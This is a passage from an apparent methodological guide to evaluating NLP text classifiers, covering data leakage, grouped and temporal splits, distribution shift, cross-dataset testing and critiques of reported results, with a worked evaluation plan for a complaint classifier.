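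Finally, Verma trained on the whole corpus and tested on LIAR, a collection of short political statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. All three models tried had an AUC between 0.54 and 0.57, where guessing gives 0.5, and all were less accurate than always answering "real". LIAR's statements average 18 words and ISOT's articles 415, so the format changed along with the source. The comparison also lacks a classifier trained on LIAR itself, which would show how well a classifier can do on such short statements.

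Researchers can remove the duplicates, the subject field and the agency's name from ISOT, but not the link between publisher and label, because the corpus was built on that link. All the real articles come from one agency, so no split of them can test whether a classifier would recognise true reporting by another.

Where each class has several publishers, the split can keep all the articles from a website on the same side. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (2021) reports that accuracy fell significantly for every model under this kind of split. A second experiment gave each website a random label and split its articles at random. The models learned the random labels about as well as the real ones, which suggests that they had been recognising websites when trained on the real labels too.

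### Leakage across the sciences

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reviews of errors from 17 fields and found leakage in every field, affecting 294 papers. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. These totals are minimums and weak evidence of how common leakage is, because Kapoor and Narayanan did not sample papers systematically and most of the reviews did not examine code.

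They distinguish eight types of leakage. Four arise when researchers do not keep training and test data fully apart: they have no test set, process the data before splitting, select features on all the data, or leave duplicates in. A fifth is giving the model information it should not have, such as ISOT's subject field. The other three concern test data that do not match the claim, because they are older than the training data, come from the same people, or are a biased sample.

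Under their definition, having texts by the same people on both sides of the split is leakage, unless the claim is about data that also shares authors with the training set, such as future messages from the company's current customers.

Leakage can also make one model look better than another. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined four studies in which complex models predicted civil wars much better than logistic regression. After they corrected the leakage, the advantage disappeared in all four.

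### What each safeguard catches

A grouped split keeps related texts on the same side. For the complaint group it works as follows:

1. Link any two messages that are near-copies, come from the same customer, or were made from one another.
2. Put messages that are linked, directly or through others, into one group.
3. Assign whole groups to training or testing, with about the same share of complaints on each side.
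4. Only then oversample, create altered versions or learn features, using the training messages alone.

Keeping related texts on the same side of the split works only if somebody recorded how they are related. Boulila and colleagues grouped altered posts with their originals, which cut near-copies in the test set to 0.4 per cent by wording and 0.8 per cent by meaning, but they could not check for shared authors or discussion threads. Grouping also shows how few independent sources a dataset has. A test set with texts from 10 customers needs the wider interval that applies to a small number of authors. If one person wrote nearly all the texts in a class, only the training set or the test set can have a realistic sample of that class.

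Removing duplicates before the split is simpler, but it leaves shared authors and loosely reworded copies in place. It also changes what the score measures. If a tenth of the company's inbox is one pasted template, a test set with a single copy gives that template too little weight, whereas a grouped split can keep every copy.

Removing duplicates also shrinks the training set, which may by itself lower the score. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) controls for this by comparing the model trained without duplicates to one trained on a random sample of the same size, with duplicates left in. It scores both models on the same clean test set.

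A metadata-only baseline is a classifier trained on everything except the text, such as the date, the subject and the channel through which a message arrived. It takes minutes to train and would have revealed the problem with ISOT's subject field. A high score suggests leakage but doesn't prove it. If the company's complaints mostly arrive through a complaints form, and future messages will carry the same information, the classifier can legitimately use it. The baseline misses cues inside the text, such as "Reuters". To find those, the group can inspect the most heavily weighted words of a simple model, or give each customer a random label and see whether the classifier can learn it.

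No split of a dataset can reveal a cue that is the same throughout it. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to read images of cheques, and kept the names, amounts, dates and backgrounds in the test set separate from those in training. One model reached an F1 of 0.983. But every training cheque was from 2024, and the model gave the date "06/05/2024" for all 400 cheques from another source.

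### Texts the language model has already read

A pretrained model may have been trained on the test texts before the group splits its dataset. Developers collect much of their pretraining text from the web, where many public datasets can be downloaded, often with their labels. Even without the dataset file, the pretraining data may include a label near the text, such as a star rating next to a film review. Grouping texts and removing duplicates in the group's own dataset cannot undo this, because the copies are in the developer's data.

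The risk depends on the model and the texts. BERT was pretrained on Wikipedia and a collection of books, so its training data is unlikely to include many labelled tweets. A recent large language model may well have been trained on ISOT, which has been public for years. The complaint group's private messages are probably not in any model's training data, unless customers posted the same complaints online.

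The cleanest way to check whether a model read public test texts during pretraining is to label new texts written after its pretraining data ended. A lower score on the new texts doesn't by itself prove that it did, because topics and wording also change over time. It helps to fine-tune an older model, whose pretraining data ended before either set was written, and score it on both. If only the newer model scores lower on the new texts, it had probably read the old ones.

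## Texts from new sources, periods and constructions

Suppose the complaint group has removed duplicates, kept each customer on one side of the split and used the test set only once. Its score of 94 per cent is then a fair estimate of accuracy on messages like the 1,000 it collected, say those that customers sent this company last year. Testing on 100,000 such messages would shrink the margin of error to about 0.15 points, but it still wouldn't measure accuracy on next year's messages, which are the ones the company wants to classify.

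Researchers call a change of population between training and use a distribution shift. The mix of topics may change, for example. Suppose 70 per cent of the messages concern bills and 30 per cent deliveries, and the classifier is right on 97 per cent of the billing messages and 87 per cent of the delivery messages:

0.7 × 97 + 0.3 × 87 = 94

If a postal strike reverses the two shares, accuracy falls to 90 per cent. The group can calculate this from its existing test set by weighting the two topics differently. But if the company launches an app and customers start complaining about it, the test set has no such messages to weight. Texts from a new source, such as another company, usually differ in several ways at the same time: they cover new topics, mix the old ones in different proportions and are written differently. The same changes happen more gradually over time.

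The wording can also change while the topic stays the same. A classifier that relies on the word "complaint" may do well on the test set and still misclassify "I have no complaints".

### When positives become rare

A change in class proportions does the most predictable damage, as the earlier drop in precision at 5 per cent complaints showed. If the classifier still finds 90 per cent of complaints and wrongly flags 5 per cent of other messages, and π is the share of complaints, then

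precision = 0.90π / ( 0.90π + 0.05(1 − π) )

| Complaints (per cent) | Complaints found per 1,000 messages | False alarms per 1,000 messages | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 180 | 40 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 45 | 48 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 18 | 49 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 50 | 0.11 | 0.20 |

When complaints fall from 20 to 2 per cent of messages, the classifier's precision falls from 82 to 27 per cent, although it treats each message as before. To keep its precision at 82 per cent, it would have to flag only 0.4 per cent of ordinary messages instead of 5 per cent.

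A random split of a dataset with 20 per cent complaints is a poor basis for predicting precision where only 2 per cent of messages are complaints. The false-alarm rate is estimated from 8 errors on 160 non-complaints, so its Wilson interval runs from 2.6 to 9.6 per cent. Precision at 2 per cent complaints could therefore be between 16 and 42 per cent.

### A hundred BERT runs with the same test score

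McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, showed that models with similar scores on an ordinary test set can generalise very differently. They fine-tuned BERT-base 100 times on MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the initial weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. On MNLI's 9,815 development examples, which were not used in training, all 100 runs scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent.

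On average, two runs gave the same answer on 93.1 per cent of these examples. At that rate of agreement, chance alone would give the scores a standard deviation of about √(0.069 / (2 × 9,815)) ≈ 0.19 points, and the best and worst of 100 equally good runs would typically be 0.9 points apart. The observed range of 1.2 points is not much wider, so anyone looking at these scores would conclude that the runs were interchangeable.

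The same runs then took HANS, a test designed to expose shallow rules. One such rule is to answer "follows" whenever every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. It works for many ordinary sentence pairs, but it fails when the second sentence swaps subject and object. HANS accepts only "follows" or "does not follow", so guessing gives 50 per cent. The table shows accuracy on four of its thirty kinds of sentence pair, with invented examples:

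| First sentence | Second sentence | Correct answer | Lowest (per cent) | Average (per cent) | Highest (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk thanked the guest | The guest thanked the clerk | Does not follow | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| The clerk near the guest saw the cook | The cook saw the guest | Does not follow | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| The clerk was thanked by the guest | The clerk thanked the guest | Does not follow | 0 | 1 | 4 |
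| The clerk was thanked by the guest | The guest thanked the clerk | Follows | 99 | 100 | 100 |

On the subject-object swaps in the top row, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent, with a standard deviation of 17 points. Some runs relied entirely on the word-overlap rule, while others had learned something about who does what to whom. MNLI could not distinguish these runs because it has few examples on which the two rules give different answers. McCoy and colleagues suspect that the different rules correspond to different local minima, which training is equally likely to reach.

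If two classifiers label a share r of the test texts differently, their scores can differ by at most r. If one message in 100 contains a phrase like "no complaints", the complaint group's test set has about two such messages. A classifier that always mislabels these messages would score only 1 point lower than one that always labels them correctly, and the group would not notice.

OPT 30B, a much larger model than BERT, also did no better than guessing on the PAWS sentence pairs, which have many words in common. The failure is therefore not limited to an old model like BERT or to simple sentences made for the test, like those in HANS.

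### Hate speech from one dataset to another

Hate-speech researchers have many datasets for roughly the same task, so they can train on one and test on another. Yin and Zubiaga describe a 2019 experiment by Swamy and colleagues, who fine-tuned BERT and tested it across four Twitter datasets. Macro F1 was 2 to 30 points lower than on the dataset's own test set. In an earlier study, two other kinds of neural network lost more than 30 points. According to *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022), the most common drop across such studies is 20 to 40 points.

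The range of 2 to 30 points partly reflects how similar the datasets are. Swamy and colleagues' models transferred well between two datasets whose creators had used similar search terms to find tweets. The harmless texts also affect transfer. In *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020) found that many harmless comments in a Wikipedia dataset were about matters specific to Wikipedia. Removing these topics from the training data improved results on other datasets without lowering the score on Wikipedia comments.

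Part of the drop arises because the datasets define hate speech differently. A classifier that applied one team's definition perfectly would still be marked wrong on some texts labelled by another team. A low score on a second dataset can therefore mean that the classifier fails on new texts, that the two teams disagree about labels, or both.

Newer models have improved transfer between datasets, but it is still often poor. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) reports that larger fine-tuned models did better on datasets they had not been trained on. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) says that progress towards hate-speech models that work in unseen domains remains limited. *PersonaHate* (November 2026) describes scoring well on one dataset but transferring poorly to others as a common failure. To address this,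 it trains models on synthetic posts, and the best reached an F1 above 70 per cent on three of four outside datasets.

### One day on Twitter

Most hate-speech datasets contain a far higher proportion of hate than social networks do, because their creators search for it. For *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) started from all of the roughly 375 million tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022. They drew 20,000 at random, excluding retweets, for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries, and three people labelled each sampled tweet. On average, 0.7 per cent were hateful.

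Tonneau and colleagues then scored publicly available detectors by average precision. On average, the detectors scored 40 per cent on existing academic datasets, 87.2 per cent on HateCheck, a set of short test cases for known difficulties, and 9.4 per cent on the random tweets. The most extreme case was Indonesian, where the best open-source classifier scored 90.2 per cent on academic data and 3.5 per cent on the random tweets.

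These figures exaggerate how much worse the detectors became at telling hate from other speech. Average precision depends on the share of positives, which is 0.7 per cent here and much higher in a dataset built by searching for hate. Some of the open-source classifiers had probably also been trained on tweets in the academic sample. The low figure is still the relevant one for a moderator, since real feeds have few hateful tweets.

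Other causes were in the texts themselves. On average, nearly a third of the 50 tweets that the best detector for each language or country ranked as most hateful were offensive but not hateful. Some, for example, insulted someone without attacking a group. Political hate was much more common in most of the samples than in academic datasets. Detectors did better where the targets of hate in academic datasets more closely matched those on Twitter (a correlation of 0.76 over the twelve samples). Performance did not correlate significantly with the amount of labelled data.

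Moderators using the best public detectors would have to read at least 10 per cent of all tweets to catch more than 80 per cent of the hateful ones. If hateful tweets occurred at the average rate, only about one in 18 of the tweets they read would be hateful. The estimates for single countries are rough. The Kenyan sample, for example, contained only 31 hateful tweets.

### Later texts

The cleanest way to measure the effect of time is to keep the test texts fixed and change the age of the training texts. Søgaard and colleagues did this with a network that generates headlines, which they tested on news articles from 2004. They compared its headlines with the real ones using ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. The network scored 20.8 when trained on articles from 1999 to 2003 and 16.1 when trained on a similar number from 1994 to 1998. Copying the article's first sentence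 scored 11.0, so using training articles that were five years older removed about half of the network's advantage over copying. One small cause was that news agencies had increasingly dropped the full stops from "U.S.".

Time does not always lower the score. Hartley (2025), in *Narratives to Numbers*, fine-tuned language models to recognise newspaper articles about uncertainty over economic policy. Human auditors had labelled 10,393 articles published between 1900 and 2012. Hartley first split them at random, then trained on articles up to 2005 and tested on 818 from 2006 to 2012:

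| Model | F1, random split | F1, later articles | AUC, random split | AUC, later articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer | 76.7 | 77.1 | 85.0 | 89.8 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 77.5 | 77.2 | 86.2 | 90.7 |

F1 was almost the same on the later test articles as on the random test set, although only 39 per cent of the later articles were positive, compared with 45 per cent of the random set. A lower share of positives tends by itself to reduce F1. AUC, which does not depend on that share, was more than 4 points higher on the later articles. An unfamiliar period should not make articles easier to classify, so the later ones were probably easier for some other reason, such as cleaner text. Hartley notes that the two test sets differ and concludes only that nothing suggests a decline.

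Ageing may still have lowered the score by a few points, a drop that the easier articles offset. Hartley could check this by scoring two models on the same articles from 2006 to 2012. One model would be trained only on older articles, and the other on an equally large sample that includes recent ones.

### The dispute over random splits

Gorman and Bedrick had recommended random splits for comparing models because a single fixed split can produce misleading rankings. Søgaard and colleagues replied that random splits are themselves too optimistic. On seven language tasks, they compared random splits with two kinds of deliberately difficult split. For the length split, they put the longest sentences in the test set. For the adversarial split, they chose test texts as far as possible from the training texts, measured by Wasserstein distance. They then collected new samples of the kind a user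 would expect the model to handle, such as text from another news agency or a later date.

The table gives their results for five of the tasks. Each figure is the percentage of a random guesser's errors that the model avoids, so a model that scores 0 does no better than guessing.

| Task | Random split | Length split | Adversarial split | New sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 96.2 | 96.0 | 94.4 | 92.7 |
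| Which word a sentence contains | 52.7 | 23.2 | 25.0 | 27.9 |
| Whether two words are swapped | 80.8 | 69.5 | 70.6 | 45.0 |
| Emoji for a tweet | 12.5 | 19.6 | −4.0 | 9.1 |
| Genre of a news headline | 68.1 | 72.0 | 63.4 | 61.8 |

The random split overestimated performance on new texts for every task, including the two not shown. Even the adversarial split overestimated it on four of the seven tasks, and it underestimated it on the other three, so it is not a reliable forecast either. The adversarial split's average squared error was about a third of the random split's, but most of that advantage comes from the two tasks in the middle of the table that test BERT's knowledge of a sentence's words. For the emoji task, the random split came much closer than the adversarial split to the result on new tweets.

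Liu and Dorr defend random splits with experiments on dividing words into meaningful parts. When they chose new words to be unlike the rest, evaluation sets from random splits overestimated average F1 by 0.15 and those from adversarial splits by 0.09, so neither gave a good estimate. But the ranking of the four models from a random split held for the new words in 78.7 per cent of cases, compared with 75.8 per cent for an adversarial split. When the new words were a random sample, the figures were 91.5 and 90.3 per cent. These advantages are small and come from a single task, and Liu and Dorr do not extend their conclusion to other tasks.

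The two sides disagree less than it seems, because a split can overestimate every model's score and still rank the models correctly. However, Søgaard and colleagues give one example in which the ranking also changed. Removing the last layer of their part-of-speech tagger lowered its result on random splits from 96.2 to 95.2, but raised it on the new sample from 92.7 to 93.0. The review *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) concludes that the right split depends on the purpose of the evaluation.

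### Splits that are hard on purpose

Later work looked for harder splits within existing datasets. Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023), in *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*, used a fine-tuned model's own view of the texts:

1. Fine-tune a model on the task and record the list of numbers with which it represents each text.
2. Group texts with similar representations into clusters.
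3. Put clusters that lie far from the others into the test set, until it has 10 per cent of the texts and the same class proportions as the training set.
4. Train a new model on the remaining texts and test it.

Four BERT-style models reached an F1 of about 82 per cent for hateful comments on random splits of 22,317 Reddit comments. On the new splits, which tested them on a region of texts that the training set hardly covered, most scores were between 0 and 25 per cent. In a parallel experiment on posts from Twitter and Gab, models trained on such splits did about as well as others on a separate random test set, so the low scores were not simply due to poor training. Züfle and colleagues found no single visible property, such as length or topic, that explained which texts were in the poorly covered region.

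*Splytters*, a free software library from November 2026, makes such experiments easy to run. It offers 31 ways of splitting a dataset, including methods based on clusters, outliers and misleading cues in the texts. In *Splytters*, Larson and Shah (2026) tested a linear classifier on five text classification datasets, using eight adversarial methods. Accuracy averaged over the classes was up to 36.1 points lower than with random splits.

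The size of the drop depended heavily on the splitting method. On SST-2, the film-review sentences, one method lowered accuracy by 29.1 points and another by 0.0. In the split that had no effect, a classifier could still tell the training sentences from the test sentences almost perfectly, but mainly because the test sentences were twice as long. Length made no difference to how well the sentiment classifier worked. An adversarial split can reveal a weakness, but the group can't treat its score as a forecast unless it has reason to expect new texts that differ in the same way.

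### Holding out whole sources

A source-based split has a more concrete meaning because it simulates the arrival of a new newspaper or company. In *Reliable News or Propagandist News?*, Faye, Icard and colleagues (2026) applied it to 3,219 English articles from propaganda outlets and 1,004 from established newspapers. RoBERTa had reached 99.7 per cent accuracy on this corpus, which they took as a warning sign. They made one split at random and another with different outlets in training and testing. In two more splits, they held out newspapers by political leaning or credibility but distributed the propaganda articles at random, so only the reliable test articles came from new sources.

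Faye and colleagues' text-only network, a small word-vector model, had 79.45 per cent accuracy and an F1 of 88.54 on the random split. On new outlets, accuracy fell to 20.54 per cent and F1 to zero. The network had probably learned nothing on either split, although Faye and colleagues describe the drop as a collapse. If 79.45 per cent of the test articles are propaganda, a model would get the random-split scores by calling every article propaganda and the new-outlet scores by calling every article reliable. Their improved model, which also used genre, topic and persuasion techniques, reached 79.45 per cent on the new outlets, which is again no better than calling every article propaganda. Results on a source-based split, like those on a random one, should therefore be compared with the scores from always giving the same answer. RoBERTa's score on the new outlets would have been more informative.

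### Matching the test to the claim

Each broader claim about the complaint classifier calls for its own test:

| Claim | Test that fits it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| It will work on next year's messages | Train on older messages and test on the newest | The newest messages may be easier or harder for reasons unrelated to age |
| It will work for other companies | Keep all messages from several companies out of training | The number of companies limits precision more than the number of messages |
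| It finds what other people regard as complaints | Test on a second corpus that another team collected and labelled | The other team may define complaints differently |
| It understands negation | Write pairs such as "I have a complaint" and "I have no complaints" | Training runs with equal test scores may differ widely |
| It is precise in the ordinary inbox | Label a random sample of the inbox | Complaints may be rare |

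To check whether labelling differences explain a drop in score on a second corpus, the group can relabel a few hundred of that corpus's texts using the group's own definition. If the score rises sharply, much of the drop came from the labels. To test negation, the group should train the classifier with several seeds and report the range of scores. A good result on negated sentences would show only that the classifier handles negation. Google's Perspective API, a widely used detector of abusive language, had an average precision of 95.1 per cent on HateCheck's English cases but 10.1 per cent on Tonneau and colleagues' random English tweets.

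Measuring precision in the ordinary inbox takes fewer labels than the rarity of complaints suggests, because the group only has to label messages that the classifier flags. With 200 flagged messages and a true precision of 27 per cent, the standard error is about 3 percentage points. To measure recall, the group also has to look for complaints among the messages that the classifier did not flag. If 2 per cent of messages are complaints, a random sample needs about 7,250 messages to include the 145 complaints required for a margin of 5 points.

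## What papers report and what each design supports

Readers need to know how many texts and training runs a paper's scores are based on to judge which of these claims it supports. Several large conferences have asked authors about this, and the answers indicate roughly what papers leave out.

### What authors say they report

Since 2020, major NLP conferences have required authors to fill in a reproducibility checklist with each submission. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 completed checklists from four conferences in 2020 and 2021. Most authors said they described how they split their data. Fewer than half said they reported summary statistics of their results, such as an average with error bars. Only four of the other 18 checklist items also got a "yes" from fewer than half.

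The exact share of "yes" answers means little, because two of the four conferences asked a narrower question, about the expected validation score for each number of tuning trials. The share changed by 27.3 points between EMNLP 2020 and EMNLP 2021, when the wording changed. Authors may also overstate what they provide. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues studied the checklists from NeurIPS 2019, a large machine learning conference, in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020). About 40 per cent of authors said they had supplied code with their submission, but reviewers confirmed this for only 71.5 per cent of those submissions.

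At the same conference, 87 per cent of authors said that they clearly defined their measures, but 36 per cent said that error bars did not apply to their results. Purely theoretical papers can explain only some of that 36 per cent, because 89 per cent of authors said that they described how they ran their experiments. At least 25 per cent of all submissions (36 + 89 − 100) must therefore have described experiments and still treated error bars as irrelevant.

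These figures don't show how many authors trained their models more than once. Two of the NLP conferences asked whether authors stated the exact number of training and evaluation runs, but a paper that reported a single run also counted as a "yes". There appears to be no newer count of papers that report several runs or an interval, and no count at all for small classification papers. The closest is Bethard's 2021 search, in which 24 of 85 papers used a single fixed seed.

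Current conference checklists cover only some of the known problems with evaluation. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* lists 22 concerns that researchers raised in 257 papers between 1981 and 2024, and compares them with the checklists of NeurIPS and the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The ACL checklist addresses eight of them and the NeurIPS checklist six. Both include items on the data split, statistical uncertainty and the limits of the claims. Neither has an item on label errors, misleading cues in the data, statistical power or the choice between random and harder splits. An author who tested on only 60 texts from a single source could therefore still answer every question truthfully.

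### Four evaluations re-read

Aityan, Claster and colleagues (2025), in *A Lightweight Approach to Detection of AI-Generated Texts Using Stylometric Features*, trained a small neural network to tell AI-generated essays from human ones. They drew 20,000 essays from a public collection of about 500,000, converted each into 68 measures of style and readability, and kept a random 10 per cent for testing. They report one set of test results, in which the network labelled 1,932 of 1,997 essays correctly (96.7 per cent, Wilson interval 95.9 to 97.4).

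This is a precise measurement of one trained network on essays from one collection, but the conclusions are broader. Aityan and colleagues write that testing their second model, a random forest, on separate data gives "confidence that the model will perform similarly on new, unseen data". This holds for new essays of the same kind. They also note that other detectors get much worse on unfamiliar domains, but a test on a random tenth of the same collection cannot show whether theirs would too.

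The paper reports the number of right and wrong answers in each class, which lets readers calculate results it doesn't state. The network flagged 28 of 997 human essays and 963 of 1,000 AI-generated ones. If 5 per cent of the essays handed in at a school were AI-generated, its precision would be about 64 per cent, meaning that more than a third of the essays it flagged would be human-written. The paper also gives the random forest's accuracy as 94, 95 and 96 per cent in different places. Calculated from the counts, it was 95.6 per cent (1,911 out of 2,000).

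*AI-Generated Text Detection in Low-Resource Languages* (2025) describes a similar detector for Urdu, built from 3,600 texts. The researchers cut the 1,657 longest texts into overlapping pieces, then split the resulting 7,667 pieces, using 80 per cent for training and 10 per cent each for validation and testing. They expected the cutting to improve the model's "ability to generalize across unseen samples".

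The 1,943 uncut texts are one piece each, and the other 5,724 pieces come from the cut texts, at about 3.5 per text. About three quarters of all pieces therefore have siblings, meaning other pieces from the same text. The training set has 6,133 pieces, which is 80 per cent of the total, rounded down. A random 80 per cent split of the pieces always gives that number, while a split of whole texts would give it only by chance. If the researchers split the pieces at random, nearly every test piece from a long text had a sibling in training, and neighbouring siblings share some of their wording.

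An interval based on the roughly 767 test pieces would also be too narrow, because pieces of the same text are not independent. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, calls this mistake pseudoreplication and advises researchers to decide what counts as one independent observation, which here is the text, before they design the experiment. Dividing the 3,600 texts between training and test sets before cutting them into pieces would have taken no extra work.

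The order of steps matters even more in the sentiment study by Alhusseini and Feizi-Derakhshi (2025), *Benchmarking ChatGPT and DeepSeek in April 2025*. They collected 4,000 app reviews and oversampled the rarer classes until negative, neutral and positive reviews were equally common. Only then did they hold out 20 per cent as a test set, which they describe as a "balanced and representative sample". Their better network, a convolutional one, reached 96.41 per cent on the 1,700 test reviews. If those reviews were independent and new to the network, the interval would be 95.4 to 97.2 per cent.

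The balanced collection had about 8,500 reviews, so each class had about 2,830. If the positive reviews were all originals, the 4,000 reviews included only about 1,170 neutral and negative ones. Oversampling expanded these to almost 5,700, so each appears nearly five times on average. Neutral and negative reviews make up two thirds of the test set, and most of them must have had an identical copy in training. The network did best on negative reviews, which were probably also the class with the most copies, since only 7 per cent of the ChatGPT reviews were negative.

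A separate problem is that the labels came from TextBlob, a program that scores sentiment from a word list, so the accuracy measures how closely the network matches TextBlob. Alhusseini and Feizi-Derakhshi conclude that deep learning outperformed the word-list method, but TextBlob would score 100 per cent against these labels. The result supports only the claim that a network can largely reproduce TextBlob's labels on reviews most of which it had already seen. Testing on unduplicated reviews, with the users' star ratings as labels, would have come closer to answering the intended question.

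*Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* improves on a single random split by adding a test set from a different source. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise, from titles and abstracts, the products of paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated research papers. They split 4,404 papers at random and kept 551 for a first test. They then tested the classifier on 6,194 other papers, for which research integrity experts had supplied the fraudulent examples independently of the first source. At an accuracy of 90 per cent, the margin of error would be 2.5 percentage points on the first test set and 0.7 on the second. The change of source matters more than the smaller margin, because it lets the researchers make a claim about fraud that other people had identified. Half the papers in each test set are fraudulent, however, so neither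 set directly measures the classifier's precision in the ordinary literature, where fraudulent papers are presumably rarer.

### What the spread of scores covers

Under the NeurIPS guidelines, reprinted in *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026), authors should state which sources of variation their error bars capture, such as the split or the initial weights. The same "± 1 point" can mean different things depending on which sources are included. The table applies only if nothing leaked between the training and test texts and nobody used the test set to choose which result to report.

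| Design | Claim it can support | What the reported spread covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One split, one run | This trained classifier is about this accurate on such texts | The draw of the test texts, if the authors give an interval | Other seeds, other training texts, other sources |
| One split, several seeds | The recipe trains reliably on this training set | Chance in training | The draw of the training and test texts, other sources |
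| Repeated splits with new seeds | The recipe reaches about this accuracy on such texts | Chance in training and in the division of the dataset | The draw of the dataset, unless the authors correct for it; other sources |
| Grouped or temporal splits | The recipe works for new customers, or on later messages | Differences between groups, if several take turns as the test set | Groups or changes unlike any in the dataset |
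| A second corpus | The classifier also works on that corpus | The draw of texts from that corpus | How much further corpora would differ |

Results from several seeds on one split can look more reassuring than they should. In *Enhancing Sentiment Classification on Small Datasets through Data Augmentation and Transfer Learning* (2026), adding altered copies of film reviews raised BERT's average accuracy over three seeds from 89.2 to 97.1 per cent. The researchers credit BERT's ability "to generalize from contextually augmented data". Close agreement between seeds suggests that training works, but if the researchers made the altered copies before splitting the data, all three runs benefited from the same leak of test information into the training set. The 8-point gain is a good reason to check whether they did.

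Repeated splits can lead to a similar overstatement. *A Unified BERT-CNN-BiLSTM Framework for Simultaneous Headline Classification and Sentiment Analysis* (2025) reports five-fold cross-validation on one collection of Bangla news. The researchers conclude from the small differences between folds that their headline classifier "generalizes well to the data distribution encountered in nature". Similar scores across folds show that the training recipe is stable on this collection. They do not support that conclusion, or even show that the classifier is accurate. The sentiment classifier in the same study was also stable, but its average F1 was 60.6 per cent and its test accuracy was 20 points below its training accuracy.

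A grouped test may need only one more training run. In *Analysing Personal Attacks in U.S. Presidential Debates* (2025), a fine-tuned BERT reached 88.8 per cent accuracy on a random tenth of the combined debate transcripts. The researchers also planned to test the model on a debate it had never seen, which is a better way to estimate its accuracy on future debates. However, a single debate provides only one observation of performance on new debates, no matter how many sentences it contains.

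Testing on several outside corpora shows how much the result depends on the corpus. *Cross-Dataset Bloom Question Classification* (2026) uses five sets of exam questions, which classifiers sort by the kind of thinking each question requires. It reports F1 scores of 0.68 to 0.82 for a support vector machine on a random 20 per cent test split of the set used for training. On the other four sets, F1 was 0.25 lower on average and ranged from 0.40 to 0.70. Testing on only one outside set could have shown either a mild loss or a severe one.

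Testing on an outside corpus can also change which model to choose. When Patel and colleagues tested their cheque readers on cheques from another source, one model's F1 fell from 0.983 to 0.593, while another's fell only from 0.906 to 0.788.

### A plan for 1,000 messages and 25 training runs

Suppose the complaint group can afford 25 training runs and no new labels. It wants to know how well its recipe works for customers it has not seen, and whether it will still work on later messages. A reasonable plan is:

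1. Write down the claim, the main measure and all settings before training. The settings can come from a published recipe, such as the one by Mosbach and colleagues, so that no runs go on tuning.
2. Link near-copies and messages from the same customer, and keep linked messages on the same side of every split.
3. Run four rounds of five-fold cross-validation, with a new shuffle for each round and a new seed for each run. This takes 20 runs.
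4. Train on the oldest 800 messages, minus any linked to the newest 200, and test on those 200. Do this with five seeds.
5. Check the training loss of all 25 runs for failures, and save every answer to every test message.

Krishnamachari treats ten seeds as a practical minimum, and the plan uses more. Moss and colleagues found that four rounds of five-fold cross-validation make better use of 20 runs than one round of 20-fold cross-validation.

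Suppose the 20 scores average 93.8 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. With Nadeau and Bengio's correction, the 95 per cent interval is 91.7 to 95.9 per cent, compared with 89.8 to 96.5 for the original single test. The interval for recall narrows more, because every round tests all 200 complaints instead of 40. If the classifiers find 89 per cent of the complaints on average, the interval is roughly 84 to 93 per cent, compared with 77 to 96 for the single test. These intervals assume that most customers wrote only once. If a few customers wrote most of the messages, the group needs Anglin's wider intervals.

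If none of the 25 runs fails, the group can say with 90 per cent confidence that the recipe fails less than about 9 per cent of the time.

Suppose the time test gives 91.5 per cent on the newest 200 messages. Comparing this directly with 93.8 per cent would be misleading, because the newest messages may be harder. The cross-validation has already tested the same messages with classifiers trained on about as many texts, including recent ones. If those classifiers scored 93.0 per cent on them, training only on older texts gives a score 1.5 points lower. That difference is three messages, too few to tell a real decline from chance.

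Krishnamachari contrasts weak result sentences, which give one number, with strong ones that state the number of runs, the uncertainty and the conditions under which the result holds. The group could defend this one:

We trained our classifier on about 800 messages from one company, with settings fixed in advance. Over 20 runs, it correctly classified 93.8 per cent of messages from customers it had not seen (95 per cent interval 91.7 to 95.9), compared with 80 per cent for always answering "not a complaint". It found 89 per cent of complaints. When we trained it only on older messages and tested it on the newest 200, its accuracy averaged 91.5 per cent over five runs. We did not test it on other companies' messages.

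If the group has to tune its own settings, the same budget of 25 runs covers nested cross-validation with five outer folds. Each fold needs four runs to compare four candidate settings on a single validation set, and one more to train with the chosen settings on the full training data, so the total is 5 × (4 + 1) = 25. The estimate is less precise, and rare failures are harder to detect because only five of the runs use the chosen settings on the full training data.

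### When more runs or labels cost too much

*Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* reports single runs because repeating the pretraining of a language model is often prohibitively expensive. It checks instead whether the same trends appear across several model sizes and training set-ups. This is a sensible substitute for repeated runs when the claim is about trends, but it does not show how much any one result would vary from run to run.

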